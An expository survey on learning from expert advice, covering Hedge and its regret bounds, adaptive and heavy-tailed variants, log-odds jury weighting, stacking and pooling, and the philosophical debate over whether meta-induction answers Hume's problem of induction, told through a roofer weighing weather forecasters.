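1. Experts who are very far behind hardly affect the game, so the first five places of an optimal pattern must form an optimal pattern for five experts. They also prove that only one exists, the one above.
2. If one expert is far ahead, an optimal pattern can put at most one other expert in the leader's team. The third-placed expert already has that spot, so everybody from sixth place down must be in the other team.
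3. The single pattern left fails in positions where three experts share the lead and all the others are level behind them.

The adversary still falls short if it chooses the pattern by the time remaining or draws it at random from a fixed mixture. Calder and Drenska had the main results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

The original conjecture was about games that start with all experts tied, and with five experts that starting position is one of those where the comb is optimal. Calder and Drenska therefore note that their solution doesn't directly refute the conjecture, since the refutation also depends on where the game goes after the start. They announce a proof for five or more experts in a companion paper, listed as in preparation.

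An adversary facing up to five experts only needs to know their order, but with six or more it also needs to know how far apart they are. In that case, nobody knows the adversary's best strategy or the exact regret it can force. This matters little for the roofer, because with ten forecasters the best possible rule can't improve on Hedge's guarantee by more than about ten mistakes in 1,000 days. With very large pools there is almost no room for improvement, even if she doesn't know T. Calder and Drenska describe an algorithm published by Cai and colleagues in 2026 whose regret after any number of rounds t is at most √((t/2) ln N) times a factor that approaches 1 as N grows. The falling learning rate in the previous section had a factor of 1.41.

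### When regret is much smaller

All of this concerns the worst case, and many games are far easier. Suppose one of N forecasters is better than all the others by a steady margin Δ per round. The learner needs about ln N/Δ² rounds to identify that forecaster, and each of those rounds adds about Δ to her regret, so her total regret is on the order of ln N/Δ however long the game lasts. If the best of ten forecasters is wrong on 10 percent of days and the others on 30 percent, ln N/Δ is 11.5. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, credit Mourtada and Gaïffas with proving that no rule can achieve a lower order of regret.

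The same arithmetic shows that regret is largest when the best expert's margin Δ is just too small to detect in T rounds. If the learner can't detect the margin, it loses Δ in every round, or ΔT in total. This equals the regret from identifying the best expert, about (ln N)/Δ, when Δ is √(ln N/T), which is about five percentage points for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. The regret is then of the order of √(T ln N).

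Regret is also small if the best expert rarely errs. If the learner knows that this expert will lose at most L points, Freund and Schapire bound the regret by √(2L ln N) + ln N. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T, and with ten experts, one of them known to be perfect, it is only 2.3. It is no better than the general bound once the best expert loses about a quarter of the rounds.

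The loss function can also make a game easy. Suppose the experts give probabilities of rain and are scored by log loss, which is −ln q for an expert who gave probability q to what then happened. An 80 percent forecast of rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. The learner starts with equal weights, forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and every evening multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome.

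Now multiply together the probabilities that she gave to each day's outcome. The result equals the plain average of the experts' own products, and an average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N of the largest. Taking −ln of both sides gives

learner's total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + ln N

So with ten forecasters she is never more than 2.3 behind the best, no matter how many days pass. Her rule is Hedge with η = 1, except that she takes a weighted average of the forecasts instead of picking one expert at random.

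Vovk's aggregating algorithm extends this to every "mixable" loss. For such a loss, there is a learning rate η that always lets the learner find a single forecast whose loss is at most −(1/η) ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−η × loss of i), whatever the outcome. Her regret is then at most (ln N)/η for any T. Squared error is mixable. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes that zero-one loss, which scores a decision as either right or wrong, is not. If two equally trusted forecasters disagree about rain, the roofer can forecast 50 percent, but she must still either strip the roof or leave it. The total loss of her forecasts can therefore stay within 2.3 of the best forecaster's indefinitely, while her decisions can, in the worst case, fall behind by an amount that grows with √T.

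### A rule that adapts

The learner seldom knows beforehand how hard the game will be, and a rule tuned for the worst case does badly in easy games. Suppose one of ten forecasters is always right and the other nine are always wrong. Follow-the-leader makes at most one mistake. Hedge, with the learning rate that minimizes the bound for 1,000 rounds, makes about 17 because it only slowly shifts weight to the perfect forecaster.

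Squint, which Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven published in 2015, is one of several methods that exploit easy games without being told about them. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, describes how it works:

1. For each expert, the learner keeps two totals. R is the sum of her own expected loss minus the expert's loss, and V is the sum of the squares of those differences.
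2. For a given learning rate η, the expert's weight is its starting weight times η × exp(ηR − η²V).
3. She doesn't choose η. She averages these weights over all rates from 0 to 1/2, with more emphasis on some rates than on others, and rescales them to add up to 1.

The V term favours experts who beat her steadily over those who beat her erratically. Suppose two experts are both 10 points ahead of her, with V equal to 20 for the first and 200 for the second. At η = 0.1, the exponential is 2.2 for the first and 0.37 for the second. The averaging in step 3 replaces tuning, because the rates that suit the data come to dominate the average.

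With equal starting weights, Squint's regret is at most of the order of √(V(ln N + ln ln T)) + ln N + ln ln T, where V is the best expert's. ln ln T is 1.9 for a thousand rounds and 2.6 for a million. V can't exceed T, so Squint's worst case is about as good as Hedge's, up to a constant factor. But once nearly all the weight is on the best expert, the learner's loss is almost the same as that expert's, so V almost stops growing. If the best expert has a steady margin Δ, V is at most about R/Δ, which makes the regret bound of the order of (ln N + ln ln T)/Δ. Neuteboom leaves out the constant factors, so we can't work out from the bound how long a game must be before Squint beats a well-tuned Hedge.

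### Losses without a limit

Hedge's guarantee needs a fixed upper limit on the losses, which someone choosing between trading strategies doesn't have. Shibukawa and Ito assume only that the average of |loss|^(1+ε) stays below some number θ, for an ε between 0 and 1. The smaller ε is, the more room there is for rare, enormous losses. They prove that the best possible regret is of the order of

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε))

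At ε = 1 the regret grows at the usual rate of √T. At ε = 1/2 it grows with T^(2/3), so going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the regret by 100 instead of about 32.

An earlier method, from Moulin and colleagues, can do worse than this when ε is below 1. It leaves a huge loss out of the weight update but still counts its square in the scale that sets the learning rate, so after one such loss the learner adjusts the weights too little from then on. Shibukawa and Ito's rule counts small deviations by their square and large ones only by their size. It achieves the best possible order of regret without knowing ε or θ. A clear margin between the experts still helps, and a learner who knows ε and θ can again keep her regret from growing with T. But halving the margin doubles her regret bound if ε is 1 and quadruples it if ε is 1/2.

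## Should trust go to the best advisor or to a combination?

Every guarantee so far compares the learner with the best single expert, but a group can do better than its best member. Suppose the roofer's five forecasters are each right on 70 percent of days and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right on 84 percent of days, because it fails only when at least three of the five are wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives the general result. If voters are independent and all have the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 percent as the group grows.

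### The best weights for independent advisors

Condorcet's voters all have the same competence, or probability of being right on the question at hand. Suppose instead that the roofer's forecasters differ in competence, and that she knows each one's competence p. Assume also that rain and dry weather are equally likely beforehand and that, whether or not it rains, the forecasters err independently of one another. One morning some of them forecast rain and the others a dry day.

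1. If it is going to rain, the probability of exactly these forecasts is the product of p for everyone who said "rain" and 1 − p for everyone who said "dry".
2. If it is going to stay dry, the probability is the same product with p and 1 − p swapped.
3. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of rain. Each "rain" multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each "dry" divides them by p/(1 − p).
4. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With w = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds is the total w of those who said "rain" minus the total w of those who said "dry".

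She should expect rain if the "rain" side has the larger total. She then picks the more likely weather every day, so no other way of using these forecasts can be right more often. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each advisor's weight is the log-odds of their competence. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman credit an earlier proof to Lloyd Shapley himself.

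A forecaster with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and one with 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. If the forecaster at 0.8 says "rain" and two forecasters at 0.6 say "dry", the roofer should expect rain, with a probability of 64 percent. It takes four forecasters at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.8. If rain is rarer than dry weather, she adds the logarithm of its prior odds to the "rain" side. When it rains on one day in five, this logarithm is −1.39, which exactly cancels a forecast of rain from one forecaster at 0.8.

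An advisor's weight depends only on that advisor's own competence, a result Shapley and Grofman call "quite counterintuitive", but the influence that weight brings depends on the other members. The table gives the probability of a correct decision for several groups.

| Competences | Best member alone | Simple majority | Log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.700 |
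| 0.7, 0.6, 0.65 | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| 0.7 (five members) | 0.700 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

In the group with two members at 0.9, the three weaker members matter only as tie-breakers when the two strong ones disagree. In the second and third groups, the best member no longer decides alone once the weakest member is raised from 0.55 to 0.65. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, for independent judges who are all slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over equal weights grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies.

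An advisor who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the roofer should treat a "dry" from someone who is right on 30 percent of days as a "rain" from someone who is right on 70 percent. Hedge can only shrink such an advisor's weight towards zero, but the roofer can add another expert who always predicts the opposite of what he says.

The weights don't have to be precise. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, describe a group whose members are right with probability 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best member should decide alone, and is right 90 percent of the time. If a badly informed chair gives that member much too little weight, the group is still right 89.8 percent of the time, because the four others can overrule the best member only if they all agree. A simple majority vote is right 82 percent of the time.

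### Why Hedge settles on one advisor

Log-odds weights stay the same however long the game lasts. A forecaster with accuracy 0.8 always has 3.4 times the weight of one with accuracy 0.6. Under Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio after 500 rounds is typically about 22,000 to 1, because Hedge weights depend on total mistakes and the gap in totals keeps growing.

Both rules have a Bayesian interpretation. The log-odds vote gives the probability of rain today, while Hedge, with log loss and η = 1, gives the probability that a particular forecaster is the one whose probabilities are true. Hedge's evening update multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) states that the weights are the posterior probabilities of the experts.

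Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one forecaster is right, so it ignores the possibility that a mixture is better than all of them. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, therefore calls it "soft model selection". He was replying to Pedro Domingos, who had found that it did worst among several ways of combining models on benchmark data. Minka argued that the other methods do better because they enlarge the set of hypotheses.

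The Bayesian learner can have no regret against the best forecaster and still do much worse than a plain average of the forecasts. Suppose forecaster A gives 90 percent to what then happens on odd days and 10 percent on even days, while forecaster B does the reverse. Over 100 days, each has a total log loss of 120.4. A plain average of their forecasts always gives 50 percent to what happens, so its loss is 69.3. The Bayesian learner's loss is 120.4, the same as either forecaster's, because every odd day moves most of her weight to A just before A is wrong.

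The same problem arises when the roofer must act on the forecasts of the five forecasters who are each right 70 percent of the time. If she follows one drawn at random, as Hedge does, she is right on 70 percent of days whatever the weights, which is 14 points below a majority vote. Littlestone and Warmuth's deterministic rule starts better, because with equal weights it is a majority vote. But with a fixed penalty factor, chance differences in the forecasters' records make the weights diverge until one forecaster usually outweighs the other four combined, and the rule's accuracy falls back towards 70 percent.

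### Entering combinations as experts

The roofer can fix this by adding "whatever the majority says" as a sixth expert, with its own record and weight. Over 1,000 days, the majority errs about 163 times. Adding the sixth expert raises Hedge's regret bound only from 28.4 to 29.9, so the roofer can expect at most about 193 mistakes, compared with 300 when she follows a single forecaster.

She doesn't need to guess which combination will do well. Abramowitz and colleagues note that five voters allow only seven distinct weighted majority rules, because many different weights make the same groups win. Assigning the forecasters to the places in each rule in every possible way gives 81 rules, including the five in which one forecaster decides alone. If she enters all 81 as experts, the bound over 1,000 days is 46.9 mistakes, 18.5 more than with the five forecasters alone. The comparison is now with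 the best weighted vote she could have chosen in hindsight, and she doesn't need to estimate anyone's competence.

The roofer can also favour simple combinations by giving them larger starting weights. With log loss, her regret against an expert with starting weight π is at most ln(1/π). *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) derives all its guarantees by treating complex strategies as experts with suitable starting weights. Five forecasters form 31 possible committees, including five with a single member. If she gives each single forecaster a starting weight of 0.1 and splits the remaining 0.5 equally among the 26 larger committees, her regret is at most 2.3 against any single forecaster and 4.0 against the average forecast of any larger committee.

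The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 20 forecasters there are more than a million committees. The regret bound for 1,000 days is still only 83, but the learner has to update more than a million weights every evening, and each additional forecaster doubles that number.

### Learning the mixture itself

When the advice consists of probabilities, the learner can learn the mixing weights directly instead of listing combinations. Thomas Cover found a way to do this in 1991, in a method for investors. An investor who rebalances daily to keep fixed fractions of her money in several stocks multiplies her wealth each day by the weighted average of the stocks' growth factors. If we replace each growth factor with the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the logarithm of her wealth becomes minus the log loss of the mixed forecast. Bayesian updating corresponds to buying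 the stocks once and never trading again. The regret of Cover's method against the best fixed fractions grows only with the logarithm of T.

*Soft-Bayes* (2019) describes an update of this kind that needs less computation. It replaces an expert's own loss with the effect that a little more weight on that expert would have had on the mixture's loss. The update then depends on the expert's probability divided by the mixture's. For the two alternating forecasters, when the weights are equal, this ratio is 1.8 on good days and 0.2 on bad days. It averages 1, so neither forecaster gains on the other in the long run.

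Statisticians call the search for the best mixture "stacking". *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) shows that online stacking is exactly the investor's problem, and reports that it predicted significantly better than online Bayesian averaging in every case tested. However, *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) found that stacking and Bayesian averaging predicted new data equally well when they weighted candidate models that a language model generated from a description of the problem. Bayesian averaging put most of its weight on one model, while stacking spread it over several.

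Averaging is not always the right way to combine probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance of rain and another gives 50 percent, the average is about 25 percent. But if the first forecaster's figures are reliable, 0.1 percent reflects very strong evidence, while 50 percent reflects none. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead and gives about 3 percent. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study how to learn the forecasters' weights in this kind of average.

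An unrestricted adversary can defeat any learner of pooling weights under log loss, because a logarithmic pool passes on one expert's huge loss. If the learner gives expert 1 at least half the weight in the first of T rounds, the adversary can make that expert assign probability e^(−T) to the outcome that occurs. The learner's log loss is then at least about T/2, which she can never make up if expert 2 says 50 percent in that round and predicts perfectly afterwards. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a method for learning pooling weights under bounded scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, but the method does not cover log loss.

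Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require every expert to be calibrated, meaning that it rains on 10 percent of the days for which an expert forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain. This requirement makes their result less general than Hedge's, although the adversary still controls how the experts' forecasts correlate. Their algorithm has an expected regret of order √T log T against the best pooling weights in hindsight. The result still holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, provided that none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

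Logarithmic pooling also ignores the added evidence when independent forecasters agree, which the jury rule counts. If two independent forecasters both give rain an 80 percent chance and it was an even bet beforehand, adding their log-odds gives 94 percent. A logarithmic pool gives 80 percent no matter how long the learner trains it, because its weights add up to 1. But if both forecasters looked at the same radar image, 80 percent is the right answer.

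### Estimating competence from a record

The jury rule needs competences, which the roofer has to estimate from her notebook. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that no rule based on such estimates is best for every possible set of competences. They analyse three ways of setting the weight of an advisor who has been right k times out of m:

- The cautious weight is k/m − ½. It works even if each advisor has answered only one question, but it cannot make full use of a single outstanding advisor.
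- The plug-in weight puts k/m into the log-odds formula. With long records it does nearly as well as known competences would. With short ones it can be absurd, since three right answers out of three give an infinite weight.
- The Bayesian weight is ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)), where α and β describe what the learner believed about the advisor's competence beforehand. It gives the lowest probability of error if those beliefs are right, though Berend and Kontorovich could not calculate that probability.

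With α = β = 1, which treats every level of competence as equally likely beforehand, a forecaster who was right three times out of three gets a weight of 1.39, and one who was right 80 times out of 100 gets 1.35. A roofer who thinks most forecasters are right about 70 percent of the time could use α = 7 and β = 3, which changes the weights to 1.20 and 1.33.

In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) estimate each expert's competence during the game. One algorithm looks for the best committee with equal votes. It starts with all the experts and estimates each one's competence with a margin of error. When two experts' margins no longer overlap, it checks whether the committee would do better without the weaker one and those below. It doesn't have to search through all committees, because the best one always consists of the top few experts. The other algorithm looks for the best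 voting weights. In each round, it calculates the weights that would be best if every expert's competence were at the top of its margin, and it learns from the result.

The regret of the committee algorithm is on the order of N ln T/ε², where ε is the smallest gap between two competences. With a gap of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000, so the bound is informative only in very long games. The simulations are more encouraging. With 20 experts and at most 10,000 rounds, the algorithm reached 98.0 percent, against 99.2 for the best committee, which had nine members. On school mathematics problems, nine language models with learned weights reached 92.7 percent, compared with 60.4 for a general-purpose learning algorithm. This comparison shows how fast the method learns, but not how much the vote improves on the best single model.

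Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) measured that gain in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. They put 1,560 questions to nine small language models and combined the answers with log-odds weights, which they inferred from the models' agreement without looking at the correct answers. The combination was right on 76.9 percent of the questions and the best single model on 75.0 percent. A plain majority vote was right on only about 63 percent, so with advisors this unequal, following the best one is much better than giving each an equal vote. The combination's gain of about two points over the best model is far smaller than the 14 points the roofer gains from five equal and independent forecasters.

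### When advisors make the same mistakes

The derivation of the log-odds weights multiplied the advisors' probabilities, which is valid only if the advisors are independent. Secret voting does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet still make correlated mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or method. A larger group then gets better at interpreting the evidence, but it will still be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

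For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth. J equally good experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98.

A weighted vote that ignores correlation can be less accurate than its best voter. Suppose the roofer has one forecaster with accuracy 0.8 and three apps with accuracy 0.65 that all repackage the same weather model. Each app has a weight of 0.62, so the three outvote the forecaster by 1.86 to 1.39, and the roofer is right on 65 percent of days instead of 80. Shapley and Grofman propose treating correlated voters as one bloc, finding the best rule within it, and giving the bloc a single weight according to its competence. The three apps then share a weight of 0.62, so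 the forecaster outvotes them.

Correlation can also make agreement evidence of error. In another of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right with probability 0.9, so a unanimous vote must be wrong. Always following the majority is right 81 percent of the time, and following it unless the vote is unanimous, then choosing the opposite, is right 82 percent of the time.

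Liu and Etesami write that their guarantees hold even for correlated experts, because the algorithms use only each expert's own competence. But the algorithms maximise accuracy according to a formula that multiplies the competences as if the experts were independent. If the experts are correlated, the guarantees therefore apply to this calculated accuracy, which the committee may never reach.

Hedge over combinations doesn't have this problem, because it weights each combination by its own record. If the roofer adds the log-odds vote of the forecaster and the three apps as a fifth expert, the vote will be wrong on about 350 days in 1,000 and the forecaster on about 200, but her regret bound is still 28.4. How much a combination can gain depends on how independent the advisors are, but she can find out whether it is worth following without assuming independence.

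## Do the guarantees justify trusting a good track record?

The roofer gives more weight to forecasters who have been right more often. If somebody asked her why past accuracy should matter tomorrow, she would probably answer that it always has. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that this answer doesn't justify her trust. Logic can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because we can suppose that it won't without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

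In 1957 the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon showed the weakness of such a circular argument by using it to defend the rule of trusting whoever has the worst record. That rule has failed in the past, so by its own logic it will succeed from now on. In *Meta-Induction*, Gerhard Schurz (2020) compares this reasoning to believing an authority because the authority says it is reliable.

Hedge relies on past success, and its regret bound seems to offer a way to justify doing so. The bound follows from mathematics alone and holds for every possible sequence of losses, including those in which the best forecasters suddenly become useless. Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, has argued since 2008 that results of this kind solve Hume's problem of induction.

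### Schurz's argument

Schurz builds on Hans Reichenbach, who in the 1930s gave up trying to show that induction will succeed. Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only thing that could. He argued that if any method can predict events, extrapolating the observed frequencies can. That is false, because a clairvoyant could predict every event correctly even if the frequencies never settled. Reichenbach answered that we could infer by induction from the clairvoyant's record that their predictions are reliable, but he never worked this out.

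Schurz works it out by separating two levels:

1. Object-induction is induction about events, such as forecasting rain because it has mostly rained so far. Nobody can show that it is the best method. For any rule that gives yes-or-no forecasts from past weather, there is a sequence of weather on which it errs every day, and some other method may be right on all those days.
2. Meta-induction is induction about methods. The learner weights every prediction method she has access to by its past success and forecasts the weighted average.
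3. In every possible world, meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as the best of those methods.
4. So far, scientific methods have predicted better than horoscopes, prophecy and the other alternatives.
5. Meta-induction therefore favours science at present, and we should use science to predict.

A method is accessible if the learner can see its forecast before she makes her own and can keep track of its record. A rule is access-optimal if, for every sequence of events and every finite pool of accessible methods, any lead the best method's success rate has over the rule's shrinks to zero. Access-optimality is the same as the no-regret property, which Hedge has.

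Schurz first used a simpler rule that weights each method in proportion to its lead over the learner and gives no weight to methods that trail her. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, gives its bound as √(N/T) per round for N methods and T rounds. With five methods and 1,000 rounds, that is 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for Hedge with a falling learning rate. With 1,000 methods and the same number of rounds, it is 100 points, which is no guarantee, while Hedge's bound is 8.

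A learner can't average yes-or-no forecasts into another yes-or-no forecast. She could draw a method at random instead, but the guarantee then assumes that events don't respond to her draw, and Schurz doesn't want to assume anything about nature in an answer to Hume. He therefore imagines a group of learners who divide their yes-or-no forecasts in proportion to the weights, and scores the group's average. Sterkenburg thinks it simpler to score one learner who forecasts probabilities.

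### From favouring science to following it

The step from 4 to 5 is harder to justify than it looks. Sterkenburg points out that the method with the most weight can still be outvoted. Suppose the roofer uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1, and her best forecaster leads each of 30 others by 20 points. He then has 7.4 times the weight of any other forecaster, but only 20 percent of the total. If he forecasts rain and all the others forecast dry weather, the combined forecast is a 20 percent chance of rain. He needs a lead of about 64 points to hold 95 percent of the weight.

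So Schurz needs a stronger premise than step 4, namely that science has been so much more successful than its competitors that its forecast nearly matches the combined forecast. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this is true. A long record helps, because under Hedge a method with a small but steady advantage eventually gets almost all the weight.

Even with this premise, Sterkenburg concludes that the argument justifies following science only for now. If science started failing next year and astrology started succeeding, meta-induction would move its weight to astrology. He still considers the result important, because we usually want to know whether to rely on science today. Schurz has since extended his method to justify general laws as well as single predictions, but he concedes that projecting these laws to all future times takes principles beyond predictive success.

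Henderson (2023) rejects even the conclusion that we are justified in trusting science for now. If a coin toss happens to agree with a careful scientific prediction, that doesn't justify tossing coins. She argues that justification passes from one method to another only if there is a reason to expect them to agree, and she finds no such reason for meta-induction and science. Meta-induction succeeds because it can exploit whatever works, whereas science, if it succeeds, does so because the world has a certain structure. Schurz (2023) replies that her condition is indeed implausible, but that his argument needs only a much weaker one.

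The roofer can avoid this dispute by acting on the combined forecast. The dispute matters only if she wants to keep the best forecaster and drop the others. The guarantee doesn't justify doing that, because it applies to the rule that keeps tracking all of them.

### Which methods belong in the pool?

Access optimality is relative to a pool, and *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* (Arnold, 2010) proved that meta-induction breaks down when the pool is infinite. Suppose the pool contains a forecaster for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. After T days, whichever of the 2^T possible sequences has occurred, some forecaster has a perfect record. If the weather is a coin toss, any learner is wrong half the time on average, so her expected regret is T/2. Hedge's bound doesn't rule this out, because with N = 2^T it is 0.59T.

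Schurz defends finite pools by arguing that people can keep track of only finitely many methods. But people keep inventing new ones, and Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the justification has to cover a growing pool. Schurz replied with *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), which extends the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. This limit comes from the bound on regret per round, √(ln N / 2T), which tends to zero only if ln N grows more slowly than T. If the number of forecasters doubled every year, the bound for a roofer who makes one decision a day would never fall below about 3 percentage points.

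That answers Arnold for any pool of methods a person could actually keep. It doesn't settle which methods in the pool count as induction, and Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that Schurz cannot tell. One proposal, from Schurz and Paul Thorn, uses John Norton's view that local facts about a subject make an inference good or bad. Bakshi's counterexample is Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's view the inference was good from the start, because a principle of crystallography supported it. But it had little or no record of success, so meta-induction would not have selected it.

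Sterkenburg responds that we needn't define scientific method exactly, as long as we agree that it exists and has done better than horoscopes. This seems good enough for that broad comparison, but it is less useful to a roofer choosing between two meteorologists who both call themselves scientific.

Bakshi's other objection is more fundamental. A forecaster who has always agreed with the best meteorologist but will start to contradict him tomorrow has the same record as he does, so any rule that uses only records must give them equal weight. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1940s with predictions that switch at some future date. If the pool contained every method that switches any number of times, half of them would forecast rain tomorrow and half a dry day, so the roofer could learn nothing from the record about which to expect. Bakshi concludes that the argument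 can't even justify following science for now.

Schurz's first reply is to leave out the switching methods because they are more complex. Bakshi answers that this assumes the world won't follow a complex pattern, which is an inductive assumption, and Schurz was supposed to argue without any. Schurz's second, mathematical reply is that the learner only has to track the methods that the switching ones are built from. A variant of her rule does nearly as well as the best sequence of these methods, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the meteorologist fails and his imitator was right to leave him, the learner will soon catch up with the imitator.

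The mathematical reply is correct, but it concerns regret over many rounds, so it doesn't answer Bakshi's objection, which is about tomorrow. The roofer could compromise by giving the switching methods tiny starting weights instead of excluding them. She would still be betting that the simpler methods will do better, but she could use her regret bound to calculate how much she could lose if she is wrong.

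Any argument from track records also assumes that people agree on what the record is. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, considers religious believers who trust prophecy because they think it has succeeded. They use the same rule as Schurz but reach a different conclusion because they accept different reports of the past. Schurz answers that a report should count only if several independent observers made it in terms that everyone can check. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the regret bound.

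### The no-free-lunch dispute

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learning algorithm does equally well. For example, suppose the roofer could face any possible sequence of 20 wet or dry days. Whatever the weather has been so far, exactly half of the sequences that match it have rain the next day, so whatever she forecasts will be right in half of them. Averaged over all the sequences, she is right on ten of the 20 days, whether she trusts the best record, the worst record or a coin.

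This is compatible with the claim that meta-induction is the best choice in every world, though the two seem to conflict. To show why, the table uses a pool of two forecasters, one who always says "rain" and one who always says "dry", and compares two ways of using them over 20 days.

| Rule | Average regret over all sequences | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow "rain" | 1.76 | 20 |
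| Hedge | 1.76 | at most 2.63 |

"Always rain" does better than Hedge in 59 percent of the sequences, but never by more than 2.63 points. In the sequence where it never rains, it does worse by more than 17 points. This matches the Santa Fe Institute's description of the theorems, which is that an algorithm can win narrowly in most cases but must then lose heavily in the others. Wolpert's theorem and Hedge's guarantee can both be true because the theorem is about the average and the guarantee is about the maximum.

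Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, similarly argues that in short games meta-induction does well when the world is regular and avoids heavy losses when it isn't, though it incurs a small regret. For infinite games, he notes that the no free lunch theorem's average gives a total probability of zero to the infinitely many worlds in which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. The average treats the weather as a series of fair coin tosses, so every method's success rate tends to one half.

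Schurz and Wolpert disagree about what the average assumes. Schurz says it amounts to believing that every sequence is equally likely, which rules out learning from the start. Wolpert replies in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2023) that the theorem still holds if one instead averages over all the probability distributions that might govern the world. Schurz answers that an even average over all distributions makes every sequence equally likely again. He is right, because such an average treats all sequences alike. Wolpert in turn accuses Schurz of assuming that every number of wet days is equally likely, which would give 20 wet days in a row a probability of 1 in 21 instead of about one in a million. Wolpert says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this assumption, but Schurz denies making it.

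Wolpert grants that meta-induction has an advantage. He classes it as a kind of free lunch that his theorems permit, which depends on correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He also describes a rival that trusts methods with bad records, and notes that for every distribution of worlds that suits meta-induction, there is another on which this rival does equally well. Schurz accepts this but replies that the learner can add the rival to her pool of methods, and will then start trusting methods with bad records if doing so works.

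The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests, since it fails for some losses, such as squared error. If all sequences are equally likely, a forecaster who says "50 percent" every day loses 0.25 a day, while one who always says either 0 or 100 percent loses 0.5 on average. Even where the theorem holds, it gives the roofer no reason to stop using Hedge. If all sequences are equally likely, no other rule will do better on average, and if they aren't, Hedge limits her regret.

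### What the bound says about the next forecast

The bound gives the roofer a reason to use a certain rule for weighting forecasters, but not a reason to believe the forecaster with the most weight, because a weight is not a probability of being right. Suppose two forecasters make every prediction by tossing a coin. Over 1,000 days, a gap of 22 mistakes between them would be ordinary. With the learning rate that minimises the bound, the one who is ahead would then have 84 percent of the weight, but his chance of being right the next day would still be 50 percent.

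Access optimality also doesn't single out a forecast for tomorrow. As Sterkenburg notes, a rule that makes arbitrary forecasts for any fixed number of rounds and then switches to meta-induction is also optimal in the long run, so by that standard every forecast would be justified today. Short-run bounds rule out most of this freedom, but rules with good short-run bounds, such as Hedge and adaptive ones like Squint, can still give different forecasts for tomorrow.

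To judge the forecaster's competence from his record, the roofer needs an assumption that the regret bound doesn't require. Suppose she assumes that his errors are independent and that his competence stays the same. If he has been right on 900 days out of 1,000, she can then be 95 percent confident that his competence is between 86 and 94 percent. Hume said nobody could justify this kind of assumption without circular reasoning. She may have good reasons for it in a particular case, for instance that he still uses the same instruments and the climate hasn't changed. But she can't derive those reasons from the regret bound, which would hold even if he were wrong every day from now on, or if his forecasts changed the outcomes they were about.

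The difference matters most when one decision is much bigger than the rest. Suppose a buyer takes advice from ten people on 1,000 small purchases and then on one that is 100 times as large. One of the ten is a swindler who gives perfect advice on every small purchase. If she can lose 1 point on the large purchase and 0.01 on each small one, she can lose at most 11 points in total, so Hedge's usual bound of about 34 is too large to be useful. If she knew the stakes beforehand, she could tune the learning rate to them. The same proof would then give a bound of about 1.1 points, which is still more than the 1 point she would lose by following the swindler on the large purchase.

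## What if advisors are good at different things, or their quality changes?

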